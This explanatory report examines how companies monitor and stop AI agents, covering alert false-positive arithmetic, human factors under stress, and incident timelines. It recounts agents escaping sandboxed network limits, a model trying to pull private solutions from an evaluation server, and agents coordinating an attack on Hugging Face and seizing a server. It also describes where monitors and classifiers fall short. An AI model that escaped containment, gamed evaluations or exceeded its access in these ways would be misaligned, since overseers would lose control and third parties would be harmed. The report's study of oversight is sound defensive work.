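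The blog also describes an agent that deleted many jobs on one of Anthropic's computing clusters. Staff learned of the agent only through the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent was trying to delete its own jobs and made a mistake, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough to investigate incidents they learn about late. According to the Mitiga executive, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and many companies keep logs for 90 days. With that limit, staff would have six days to copy the evidence before the system deleted it. According to a letter from US Rep. Casar's office, Anthropic's earliest incident of 2026 went undetected for roughly three months.

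### Single actions and whole runs

A gate usually checks one action at a time. Suppose a company requires approval for refunds above $100, and an agent makes 40 refunds of $90 to the same card. Each refund passes the gate, although they total $3,600. A monitor that tracks the whole run can add them up.

OpenAI said in July 2026 that it had adopted this kind of monitoring after failures of its long-running model. In one of them, the model was supposed to solve a problem but tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions from the server that evaluated the answers. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome that nobody would approve. Its new monitor checks the whole run for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. If it finds them, it pauses the session and alerts the user.

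To test the monitor, OpenAI recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, though the model did not always repeat its earlier actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It published no detection rate or false-alarm rate. One of the misses was a command to end every process on the machine that the model had permission to end. The command timed out before it ran, but an operator might reasonably still consider the miss serious, because the timeout was luck.

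Monitoring whole runs can reveal a pattern only after several actions. By the time a monitor detects the series of refunds, some of the money has gone. Irreversible actions therefore still need their own check beforehand. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such a check for the company's test environments. When a classifier detects that a model is aggressively probing the environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

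Some patterns appear only when multiple runs are compared. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen keys against its customers, and it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is partly why it is moving towards 30-day storage of data from its most capable models.

Monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which can reveal a harmful plan early. However, The Next Web reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said this reasoning does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. An agent's actions are often enough to justify stopping it. For example, staff can halt an agent that is closing the wrong accounts without knowing why it is doing so.

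### Nine true alerts among a thousand false ones

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor detects 90 percent of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of harmless ones. It produces

10 × 0.9 = 9 true alerts and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is true. In general, if *π* is the share of sessions that are harmful, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the probability that an alert is true is

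*dπ* / (*dπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

Harmful sessions are so rare here that the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Detecting every harmful session would add only one true alert and leave the thousand false alerts in place.

| False-alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

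Test results can hide this problem. If a developer tests the same monitor on a set of sessions, half of them harmful, 99 percent of its alerts will be true. Buyers therefore need to know the monitor's false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

Anyone using a monitor's false alarm rate needs to know whether it applies to sessions or to actions. If a monitor checks each action separately, with a 1 percent chance of a false alarm each time, it will raise at least one in about 39 percent of healthy sessions with 50 actions, assuming the errors are independent. Alarms can therefore interrupt much of an agent's ordinary work even when the rate sounds low.

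A second check can remove many false alerts. Suppose a slower, more careful monitor reads all 1,009 flagged sessions and keeps 95 percent of the true alerts and 5 percent of the false ones. About 50 false alerts and eight or nine true ones remain, so roughly one in seven of the remaining alerts is true. The overall detection rate falls slightly, to 85.5 percent. The calculation assumes that the second monitor doesn't share the first one's mistakes, which is doubtful if both are language models reading the same transcript.

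### Which alerts should stop an agent automatically

If a company kills every session flagged by the original 1,009 alerts, it destroys the work of 1,000 healthy agents to stop nine harmful ones. This is better than ignoring the alerts only if each true stop prevents more than 111 times the harm that a false stop causes. A true stop therefore has to prevent more than about $44,000 of damage if killing an agent loses $400 of work, as in the earlier example, but only more than about $222 if the company uses a brief pause that costs $2.

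Sending every alert to a person avoids the false stops but takes time. At five minutes each, 1,009 alerts take 84 hours to review, a full day's work for about 11 people. The agents keep acting while they wait for review. If a reviewer reaches each alert after 20 minutes, nine harmful agents each making 12 writes a minute will have made 2,160 more wrong writes. People who see mostly false alarms may also start to dismiss true ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer. Those reviewers were judging training material, not a running agent, but their task was similar.

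A sensible compromise is to let the monitor pause the agent and let a person decide whether to kill it. Pausing all 1,009 sessions for 20 minutes delays the healthy agents by about 333 hours in total and prevents the 2,160 wrong writes, if the pause works as a barrier. The company can reduce the delay by holding only consequential actions, so that paused agents can keep reading and planning. An automatic kill makes sense where little useful work would be lost, as in Anthropic's test environments, or where a single action could do enormous damage.

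OpenAI's monitor for long runs divides the reviewing among users, who each know what the agent was supposed to do. But a user who wants the work finished has a reason to let the agent continue. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt less often. None of these arrangements helps with the tenth harmful session, which raised no alert, so limits on an agent's speed and permissions are still necessary.

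### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) makes pausing the default in doubtful cases. If monitoring finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff therefore need evidence to let a run continue, whereas in many organisations they would need it to justify a stop.

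The company also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system first surfaces concerning activity. This is separate from the 30 minutes staff have after an alert. If both steps took the full time, an hour would pass before the pause. An agent making 12 writes a minute could make 720 in that hour, in addition to those it made before the system detected anything.

The rule also depends on people carrying it out. When staff halted the training run by hand the following month, they took far longer than 30 minutes. An automatic timer would remove that dependence.

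Either version needs enough reviewers. If the 1,009 alerts in the example arrived evenly over a day, about 42 would come in each hour, but three reviewers could clear only 36. After about three hours, a new alert would wait half an hour before anyone opened it, and a timer would start pausing healthy sessions. The pauses would be inconvenient, but the system would still fail closed. OpenAI limits the load by reserving the rule for its highest-priority alerts.

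### The cost and coverage of monitoring

OpenAI monitors runs in stages. Detectors that read a model's internal activity check every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. For Astra, which OpenAI thought might have critical cyber capabilities, the company requires this monitoring during all tool use, including outside training and evaluations.

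Staging saves a great deal of computation. Suppose the detectors use 2 percent as much computing power as the session they watch, and a full investigation uses as much as the session itself. Running the detectors and investigating every session would add 102 percent to the computing power that the sessions use. Investigating only the 5 percent of sessions that the detectors flag would add 7 percent.

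The 20 percent overhead mentioned earlier is OpenAI's own rough estimate, measured as a share of the compute used to produce the monitored output, and it varies substantially between workloads. At that rate, a company that monitored half of its inference would add 10 percent to its total inference compute. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its inference it monitors, and a spokesperson said that customers would not pay for the monitoring.

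Anthropic says that about half of the tokens from its common internal agent harnesses reach a monitor that reads both the prompt and the model's output, ai.rud.is reports. A second stage filters out false positives and sends about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. This monitoring is offline. It examines actions after they have happened, so it can lead to a stop but cannot prevent the first harmful action. In late August, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

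To catch a harmful run, the monitor must read the relevant part and flag it, the filter must keep the flag, and the reviewer must recognise the problem. Reading half of the tokens therefore does not mean catching half of the harmful runs. A monitor's advertised detection rate of 90 percent also describes only one of these steps. If a company's monitor covers 80 percent of harmful runs and each of the other three steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the company catches 0.8 × 0.9³, or about 58 percent, of harmful runs.

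### What companies report about their own monitoring

Few companies publish even this much, so the evidence about ordinary businesses comes from surveys, usually sponsored by firms that sell monitoring or security products. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents. The respondents' organisations, in North America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, each had at least 1,000 employees and were deploying or evaluating agents, according to Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

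SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports how quickly survey respondents said they could detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Within minutes, using automated mechanisms | 32.2% |
| Within hours, with manual steps | Nearly 55% |
| During a scheduled review | 8% |
| Only after measurable impact | 4% |

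Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports that seven of the organisations most often learned of such behaviour first from a customer or partner. Finding the agent is itself an obstacle because 47 percent had no automated, central inventory of their agents, according to TechInformed. In a separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, only 15 percent of respondents said that more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner.

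Detecting an agent is also easier than establishing what it did. In a survey by WanAware, which sells observability software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could root out rogue agents, but only 26 percent thought they could measure the agents' impact within minutes. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports these results without the sample size or the wording of the questions. Rubrik, a data-recovery company, claims in a press release carried by AAP that two-thirds of organisations can't tell what their agents did five minutes ago.

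All of these figures are self-reported, and nobody timed the respondents during an incident. The sponsors profit if the results look alarming, while managers may overrate their own controls. In the Cequence survey, 94 percent were confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 33 percent gave new agents just the access their task required, which suggests some overconfidence. The 32 percent who say they can achieve containment within minutes may also be overconfident.

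## Studies of people who must act under pressure

Managers who say they could contain an agent within minutes assume that someone will respond well to the alert. That person has to notice the problem, diagnose it, and act. In the account-closing example, the engineer on duty must spot one alert among many, realise that a misread date format is causing the closures, and order a stop.

### What stress does to attention and judgement

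Stress narrows attention. In a 1959 review, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook concluded that people use fewer of the cues around them as they become more aroused. Mark Staal's review for NASA, *Stress, Cognition, and Human Performance* (2004), describes the same pattern in later research, in which people concentrate on what they take to be the main task and neglect everything else. Narrowed attention can help when everything else is irrelevant, but an engineer absorbed in database errors may miss that the agent has also begun to email customers.

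Stress also makes people settle on an answer too early. Giora Keinan (1987) asked 101 students to solve decision problems on a computer, some of them under the threat of electric shocks. The threatened students more often answered before looking at all the options, and they searched less systematically. Keinan set no time limit, so a shortage of time cannot explain the difference. In an incident, an operator might similarly accept the first explanation that fits, such as a slow database, and restart the agent.

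In laboratory experiments, acute stress impairs thinking modestly on average. In a meta-analysis by Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), it lowered working memory by about 0.2 standard deviations and the ability to switch between ways of thinking by about 0.3. A typical stressed person would therefore score at roughly the 42nd percentile of unstressed people on the first measure and the 38th on the second. Most of these experiments used mild stressors, such as giving a speech or holding a hand in cold water, and real emergencies may have larger effects.

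According to Staal, well-practised actions hold up better under pressure than unfamiliar ones, so pressing a familiar stop button is less of a problem than finding the right run to stop. An engineer on call at night may also have just woken up. Wertz and colleagues (2006) tested nine people and found that they did arithmetic worse just after waking from a full night's sleep than after 26 hours awake. The impairment was greatest in the first three minutes, when someone woken by an alert would be trying to understand it.

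A written procedure can make up for some of this. Arriaga and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated surgical crises, such as a cardiac arrest, with and without a checklist for the crisis. The teams missed 6 percent of the critical steps with the checklist and 23 percent without it. A checklist for agent operators could cover how to find the run's identifier, which stop to use, and how to confirm that the agent has stopped acting. But the surgical checklists were for known kinds of crisis, and a new kind of agent failure may not match any checklist.

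Practice under pressure also helps. Saunders and colleagues (1996) combined 37 studies of stress inoculation training, in which people learn how stress affects them and then rehearse under increasing pressure. The training reduced anxiety and had a correlation of about 0.3 with improved performance. But skills learned in one form of exercise may not transfer to another. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on emergencies they had trained for. The pilots responded well when an emergency unfolded as it had in training, but more slowly and less consistently when it came unexpectedly.

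### Losing track of an automated system

Someone who supervises an agent usually has little to do until it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person, who must take over when the automation cannot cope. The task is hardest then, and the person has had little recent practice. Bainbridge also points out that if a computer makes decisions because it is faster or considers more factors than a person, nobody can check those decisions properly in real time.

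Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested how well people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system whose help ranged from none to full automation, and then the system failed. Those who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions afterwards. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well. Participants who had stayed involved in the decisions lost less of this understanding. Endsley and Kiris attribute the loss mainly to the change from working through a problem to watching the system solve it.

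This implies that a scrolling log is not enough for an agent's supervisor. An engineer may see every closure in the log and still not know why the agent chose those accounts. A remedy consistent with the experiment is to involve her in a few important choices, such as the rule for which accounts count as dormant. Reviewing that rule before the run takes a minute and could reveal the misread date format. Approving 12 closures a minute would keep her busy without necessarily improving her understanding.

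### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid indicates instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of omission, when people overlook a problem because the aid has not flagged it, and errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both with 80 students on a simulated flight task. Some had a monitoring aid that was usually right, and all had gauges they knew were accurate. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, while those with only the gauges did so 97 percent of the time. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

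Professionals make the same errors. Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false engine-fire warning that their other instruments contradicted. The pilots shut down the healthy engine, although they had said beforehand that such a warning would not be enough on its own to justify doing so. Similarly, a faulty monitor could lead staff to stop an AI agent's healthy run or leave a harmful one running.

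In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Paul Robinette and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each of 26 participants to a meeting room, navigating badly for half of them. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. The robot pointed to an unfamiliar exit, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving the way they had come in. In small follow-up trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, and most participants still did not leave by the entrance they knew.

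Some participants may have guessed that researchers would not put them in real danger, or assumed that a robot in a building fire knew something they did not. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that people would follow a faulty robot in a real fire. It does show that people who see a machine fail once may still trust it in their next task, even minutes later, so a company should not assume that a minor mistake by an agent will make its staff more careful later that day.

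In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. People become complacent, checking the automation too little, mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. Giving one reviewer fewer tasks may therefore help more than adding a second reviewer who is just as busy.

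Training in which an automated aid sometimes fails helps to some extent. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants diagnose faults in a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Practice sessions for agent operators could likewise include a monitor that misses a harmful run.

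### How people supervise coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and attributes inattention to "approval fatigue". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. But users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents for approval. Some of these rejections surely reflect taste rather than danger, but the higher rate suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with one command among dozens.

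A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of commands if one in a hundred deserved refusal. To find out what reviewers miss, Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a plainly dangerous command, which could not run. Anthropic gave the same commands to its auto mode classifier, which decides whether each action may go ahead. The published totals imply the following results.

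| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89 percent. Requiring approval from both would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. In practice the combination might do better, because a person who sees only a few doubtful requests can give each more thought.

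The testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the testers who got through that many requests may also have been the fastest to click. Testers may have cared less about a test environment than they would about their own code. Anthropic was also testing its own product and favours the switch to automatic checks. Even if these factors made the testers look worse than ordinary users, a 13.6 percent catch rate is too low for a company to rely on repeated approval requests as its main protection.

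Too many permission requests also lead people to turn the requests off. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets Claude Code run some commands without asking. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run nearly anything, so they effectively allowed every command.

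The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic reports that in an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. It blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. Anthropic says the classifier is no substitute for careful human review of critical infrastructure.

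The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive justification from the agent cannot sway it. This bears on automation bias because a human reviewer usually reads the explanation first. Showing reviewers the command and its likely effect before the explanation might help, though Anthropic's experiment did not test this.

After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system stops the agent and asks a person to decide. If the agent has no user interface, the system ends the process instead. People therefore review a few cases that already show a pattern, which is a better use of their attention than a stream of routine requests.

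Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's study of how people use the tool found that new users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, The Decoder reports. By about 750 sessions of use, the share exceeded 40 percent. Experienced users interrupted the agent in roughly 9 percent of turns, compared with about 5 percent for new users, according to Blockchain News. Users who approve each command can refuse a bad one at the prompt, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt it. The higher interruption rate may therefore reflect a different way of supervising more than greater vigilance.

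*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's repost of the study, cautions that users may also be adjusting the settings to suit an existing preference for independence. Interruption rates don't show whether people interrupt in time. An interruption to correct the agent's style counts the same as one that prevents a deletion, and harmful actions the user never noticed are not counted.

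### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Alerts in an emergency can arrive all at once, unlike approval requests, which arrive one at a time. On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several of its processes. About five hours later, roughly 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped from a broken pipe and exploded. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

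At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, a control valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept entering a vessel that it could not leave. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive of its investigation, lists several reasons why the operators did not regain control. Their screens gave no overview of the process, there were too many alarms, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

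According to the full report, two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. The control system marked 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, so the label did little to show which ones mattered. Comparing the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have revealed that liquid was building up. No single alarm showed this, and acknowledging the alarms took up the time the operators needed to work it out.

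Later guidance from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association treats up to ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive. Agents could easily trigger more than 100, and stopping them can itself cause a flood of alarms. If an administrator revokes a credential that 200 agents share, and each agent retries once a second, the logs record 12,000 errors a minute. An agent that is still running on another credential produces no errors and is easy to overlook.

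Companies can reduce the alert load by grouping alerts by run, suppressing the errors that a stop is expected to cause, and listing the agents that are still taking actions. There is evidence from hospitals that cutting alarms is feasible. Whalen and colleagues (2014) changed the settings of heart monitors on a ward in Boston so that they sounded only when a nurse needed to act. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, and staff reported no harm to patients from the change. The study covered one ward for a short time and did not directly measure whether nurses responded faster to real emergencies.

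Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that about 90 percent of their participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. If staff behave the same way when fewer than one alert in a hundred is true, as in the earlier monitoring example, they will ignore nearly all the alerts.

### Estimating the chance of a wrong diagnosis

Nuclear engineers have long used human reliability analysis to estimate how likely people are to fail at a given task, so that a plant's risk calculations can include its operators as well as its equipment. SPAR-H, a method developed for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), starts with a basic error probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst then multiplies this probability by factors for conditions such as available time, stress, task complexity and training.

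Suppose the engineer in charge of the account-closing agent would normally need three minutes to diagnose the fault, but serious harm begins after two. SPAR-H calls this barely adequate time and multiplies the error probability by 10. Extreme stress multiplies it by another 5:

0.01 × 10 × 5 = 0.5.

On this estimate, she would get the diagnosis wrong half the time. With the same two multipliers, the estimated probability of an error in carrying out the stop is 0.001 × 10 × 5 = 0.05, a tenth of the figure for diagnosis. The calculation also gives a rough idea of which changes would help most.

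| Conditions for the diagnosis | Calculation | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Barely adequate time, extreme stress | 0.01 × 10 × 5 | 50% |
| The same, with a good diagnostic procedure | 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 0.5 | 25% |
| Barely adequate time, high stress | 0.01 × 10 × 2 | 20% |
| Normal time, extreme stress | 0.01 × 1 × 5 | 5% |
| Barely adequate time, extreme stress, obvious fault | 0.01 × 10 × 5 × 0.1 | 5% |

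Giving the engineer enough time cuts the estimate by a factor of ten, and so does making the fault obvious, for instance with a display that shows closures of recently active accounts. An automatic pause could provide the time by keeping the problem from getting worse while she diagnoses the fault.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. SPAR-H reserves extreme stress for conditions in which most people's performance would deteriorate drastically. A flood of wrong account closures might count only as high stress, which would lower the estimate to 20 percent. The two factors also overlap. The method treats the feeling of time pressure as stress and the shortage of time as a separate factor, so an analyst could easily count the same problem twice.

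The arithmetic has an oddity as well. When three or more conditions are adverse, SPAR-H applies a correction to keep the result below 1:

*P* = 0.01 × *M* / (0.01 × (*M* − 1) + 1),

where *M* is the product of the multipliers. If the diagnosis is also moderately complex, which has a multiplier of 2, *M* is 100 and the corrected result is 0.503. A harder task thus has almost the same estimated error as before, because the correction did not apply to the first calculation.

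Most of the multipliers come from a 1983 handbook that relied heavily on expert judgement. The NRC later took part in an international study that compared the predictions of several such methods with how real crews performed in a reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that calculated and experimental results differed by "close to three digits", meaning a factor of hundreds. It adds that unclear guidance led analysts to approach the same task differently.

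The NRC later developed another family of methods, IDHEAS, partly to reduce these differences between analysts. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes one version. Neither SPAR-H nor IDHEAS was built for people supervising AI agents. A company could reasonably use the SPAR-H table to compare two designs for its stop procedure, but it should not report 50 percent as a measured failure rate in a risk report.

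### Hesitating over a costly stop

Even an engineer with the right diagnosis may not act on it. Stopping a healthy agent has a visible cost and an obvious culprit, whereas harm from waiting can look like the agent's fault. Suppose an unnecessary stop would cost the company $20,000 and failing to stop a faulty agent would cost $60,000. The company does best if she stops the agent whenever the chance of a fault exceeds

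20,000 / (20,000 + 60,000) = 25 percent.

Suppose a false stop costs 20,000 and a missed fault costs 60,000. An operator should then stop the agent when the probability of a fault exceeds 20,000 / (20,000 + 60,000), or 25 percent. If she expects so much blame for a false stop that she gives it three times the weight, her threshold rises to 60,000 / (60,000 + 60,000), or 50 percent, and she lets the agent run in every case between the two. At the Milford Haven refinery, staff kept the unit running for hours under conditions that called for a shutdown.

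Agreeing on a trigger in advance should make the decision easier, since the engineer then only has to recognise that the condition has been met, but it doesn't guarantee that people will act. Airline crews are supposed to break off a landing and go around if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise unstable below a set height. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that they did so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches. Most of the others ended in a safe landing, so crews learn that breaking the rule is usually harmless.

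The foundation recommended setting criteria that pilots would find more credible and leaving less room for subjective judgement. For agents, a trigger such as "stop after five closures of accounts used in the past month" is easier to follow than "stop if behaviour seems abnormal". Managers also have to accept the false stops it causes. If they question an engineer at length after each one, her threshold for stopping the agent will rise again, whatever the written policy.

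Unclear authority adds a different delay. In an experiment by Darley and Latané (1968), students heard over an intercom what seemed to be another participant having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85 percent sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 percent of those who believed four others were listening. A meta-analysis of more than 7,700 participants by Fischer and colleagues (2011) also found that people help less when others are present, but the effect was weaker in situations they saw as dangerous.

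An alert posted in a channel with 30 members has the same weakness, because each member may assume that another is handling it. Paging one named person, and a named deputy if the first does not answer, avoids this. The person paged also needs permission to stop the agent without consulting anyone. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, uncertainty about who could order an emergency disconnection delayed the response to the 2010 blowout. The confusion at OpenAI over whether a training run should have stopped automatically suggests that AI companies can have similar trouble, even when their staff are technically skilled.

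An automatic stop avoids the hesitation. The best comparison of warnings with automatic action comes from cars. Jessica Cicchino (2017), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared the crash records of vehicles with and without collision warnings and automatic braking. Warnings alone reduced the rate at which cars hit the vehicle in front by 27 percent, while warnings with automatic braking reduced it by 50 percent. Many drivers evidently failed to brake in time even with a warning.

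Automatic braking works well partly because the danger is easy to measure and an unnecessary stop is usually brief. An automatic pause suits an agent under the same conditions. A person should then decide whether to restart the agent, because the program that paused it may be unable to detect whether the cause has gone. Automation bias can affect that decision too. If the screen shows a green "safe to resume" label, many people will probably click it, so the procedure should require the engineer to state what went wrong and what has changed before the agent can continue.

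### What carries over from cockpits and control rooms

A pilot watching an autopilot and an engineer watching an agent both supervise something that is usually right, have little to do for long periods, and must then intervene quickly. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, much as the students using a monitoring aid missed events. The general findings on complacency and alarm load therefore probably apply to people supervising agents, but the percentages do not, because they depend on the task, the quality of the display and how often the automation fails.

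An AI agent's supervisor is in several ways worse off than a pilot or reactor operator. Pilots and reactor operators train for years, hold licences and rehearse emergencies in simulators, while the supervisor may be an office worker with other duties. The supervisor also lacks the equivalent of a pilot's instruments, which measure height and speed directly, and often has to judge whether a fluent piece of text or a reasonable-looking command is right. The agent may supply a convincing explanation for it. The supervisor may also be responsible for 50 agents at once, each doing a different job.

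Engineers have a great advantage over pilots and reactor operators because they can pause most office agents for 20 minutes with little harm. A pilot cannot stop an aircraft in mid-air to think, and an operator who shuts down a reactor still has to cool it. If a company uses this advantage, its engineer does not have to diagnose a fault in two minutes at three in the morning. She only has to recognise that something may be wrong and press pause, provided that the pause blocks the agent from taking further actions.

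## Incidents in which AI agents had to be stopped

On 20 September 2026, an agent at OpenAI kept running for two and a half hours after a reviewer had seen an alert about it. The details of this case and the next four come mostly from people who were involved. Each case is divided into onset, detection, decision, stop and recovery, although some of the times are unknown.

### OpenAI's training run of 20 September 2026

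OpenAI was training the agent on search tasks and meant it to work from a stored copy of the web, without live internet access. The agent reached a public chatbot anyway and sent it a test question, then 18 more, according to OpenAI's report as quoted by Business Standard. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) gives the times of the alert and the acknowledgement.

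| Stage | Event | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The agent gets outside its network limits | Hour unknown |
| Detection | A monitor raises an alert | Within 15 minutes |
| | A reviewer acknowledges the alert | 3 minutes later |
| Decision | The run does not stop automatically, and staff are unsure whether it should have | Unknown |
| Stop | Staff end the run by hand | About 2.5 hours after the acknowledgement |
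| Recovery | OpenAI adds network controls and pauses work on its most capable models | Announced on 25 September |

The run lasted at most about 168 minutes from onset to stop, and 150 of those minutes came after a person had acknowledged the alert. An instant alert would have shortened the run by at most 15 minutes. An agent making 12 writes a minute, as the account-closing agent did, would have made 1,800 wrong changes in those 150 minutes.

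吴 (2026), in *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV, says the review team intervened at the three-minute mark. OpenAI says a reviewer acknowledged the alert at that point, which means only that somebody had seen it. A reader of the CCTV report would conclude that people acted within minutes and the system was slow to respond, whereas in OpenAI's account the people themselves were uncertain.

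The automatic stop may have added to that uncertainty. A reviewer who expects the system to end a bad run, and then sees the run continue, could conclude either that the stop has failed or that the system has classified the run as acceptable. Without an automatic stop, she would have known that the decision was hers. She could have told which it was from a screen that showed "stop ordered, not confirmed" or "no stop ordered". OpenAI has not explained what staff could see, so this is a guess, but it fits the experiments in which people overlooked problems that an automated aid had not flagged.

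It is also unknown how much of the 150 minutes staff spent deciding to stop the run and how much they spent stopping it. If the decision took most of the time, the remedy is clearer authority. If they decided quickly but could not find the right control, a faster switch such as Control Room, which OpenAI announced seven weeks later, would have helped. It is unclear how many of the 18 questions the agent sent after the alert, and therefore how many a prompt stop would have prevented. OpenAI already had a month-old rule that staff should pause a suspect run within 30 minutes, but it covers only the most serious alerts, and it is unknown whether this was one of them.

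OpenAI had approved the run on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that "monitoring would detect attempts that succeeded". The first assumption was wrong, but the second held. Most of the time passed between detection and the end of the run, a delay that neither assumption addressed.

Recovery was unusual because the model was still in training, and closing the network gap would not remove whatever it had learned from its runs. OpenAI decided not to resume training that model, even though the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. TechSpot reports that the company plans a fresh run with further alignment work. OpenAI also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.

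The wider pause covered training, evaluation and tool use for the company's most capable models. OpenAI's report links it to the 20 September run, though some coverage confused it with separate news, disclosed on the same day as the pause, about agents and US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Micah Carroll, an OpenAI manager, as saying that all inference for those models remained stopped. Kahn also notes that Transluce, an independent research firm, had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not commented, and the 20 September run may not have been the only one that needed stopping that weekend.

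### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI called the September run much less severe than some earlier incidents. In the worst of those, hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not know its own agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. The times below are in UTC and come from a detailed chronology that OpenAI published in August. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had engaged, helped validate the key findings.

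| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 5 July | After an internal server fails, responders find that agents had taken control of it, and shut it down |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
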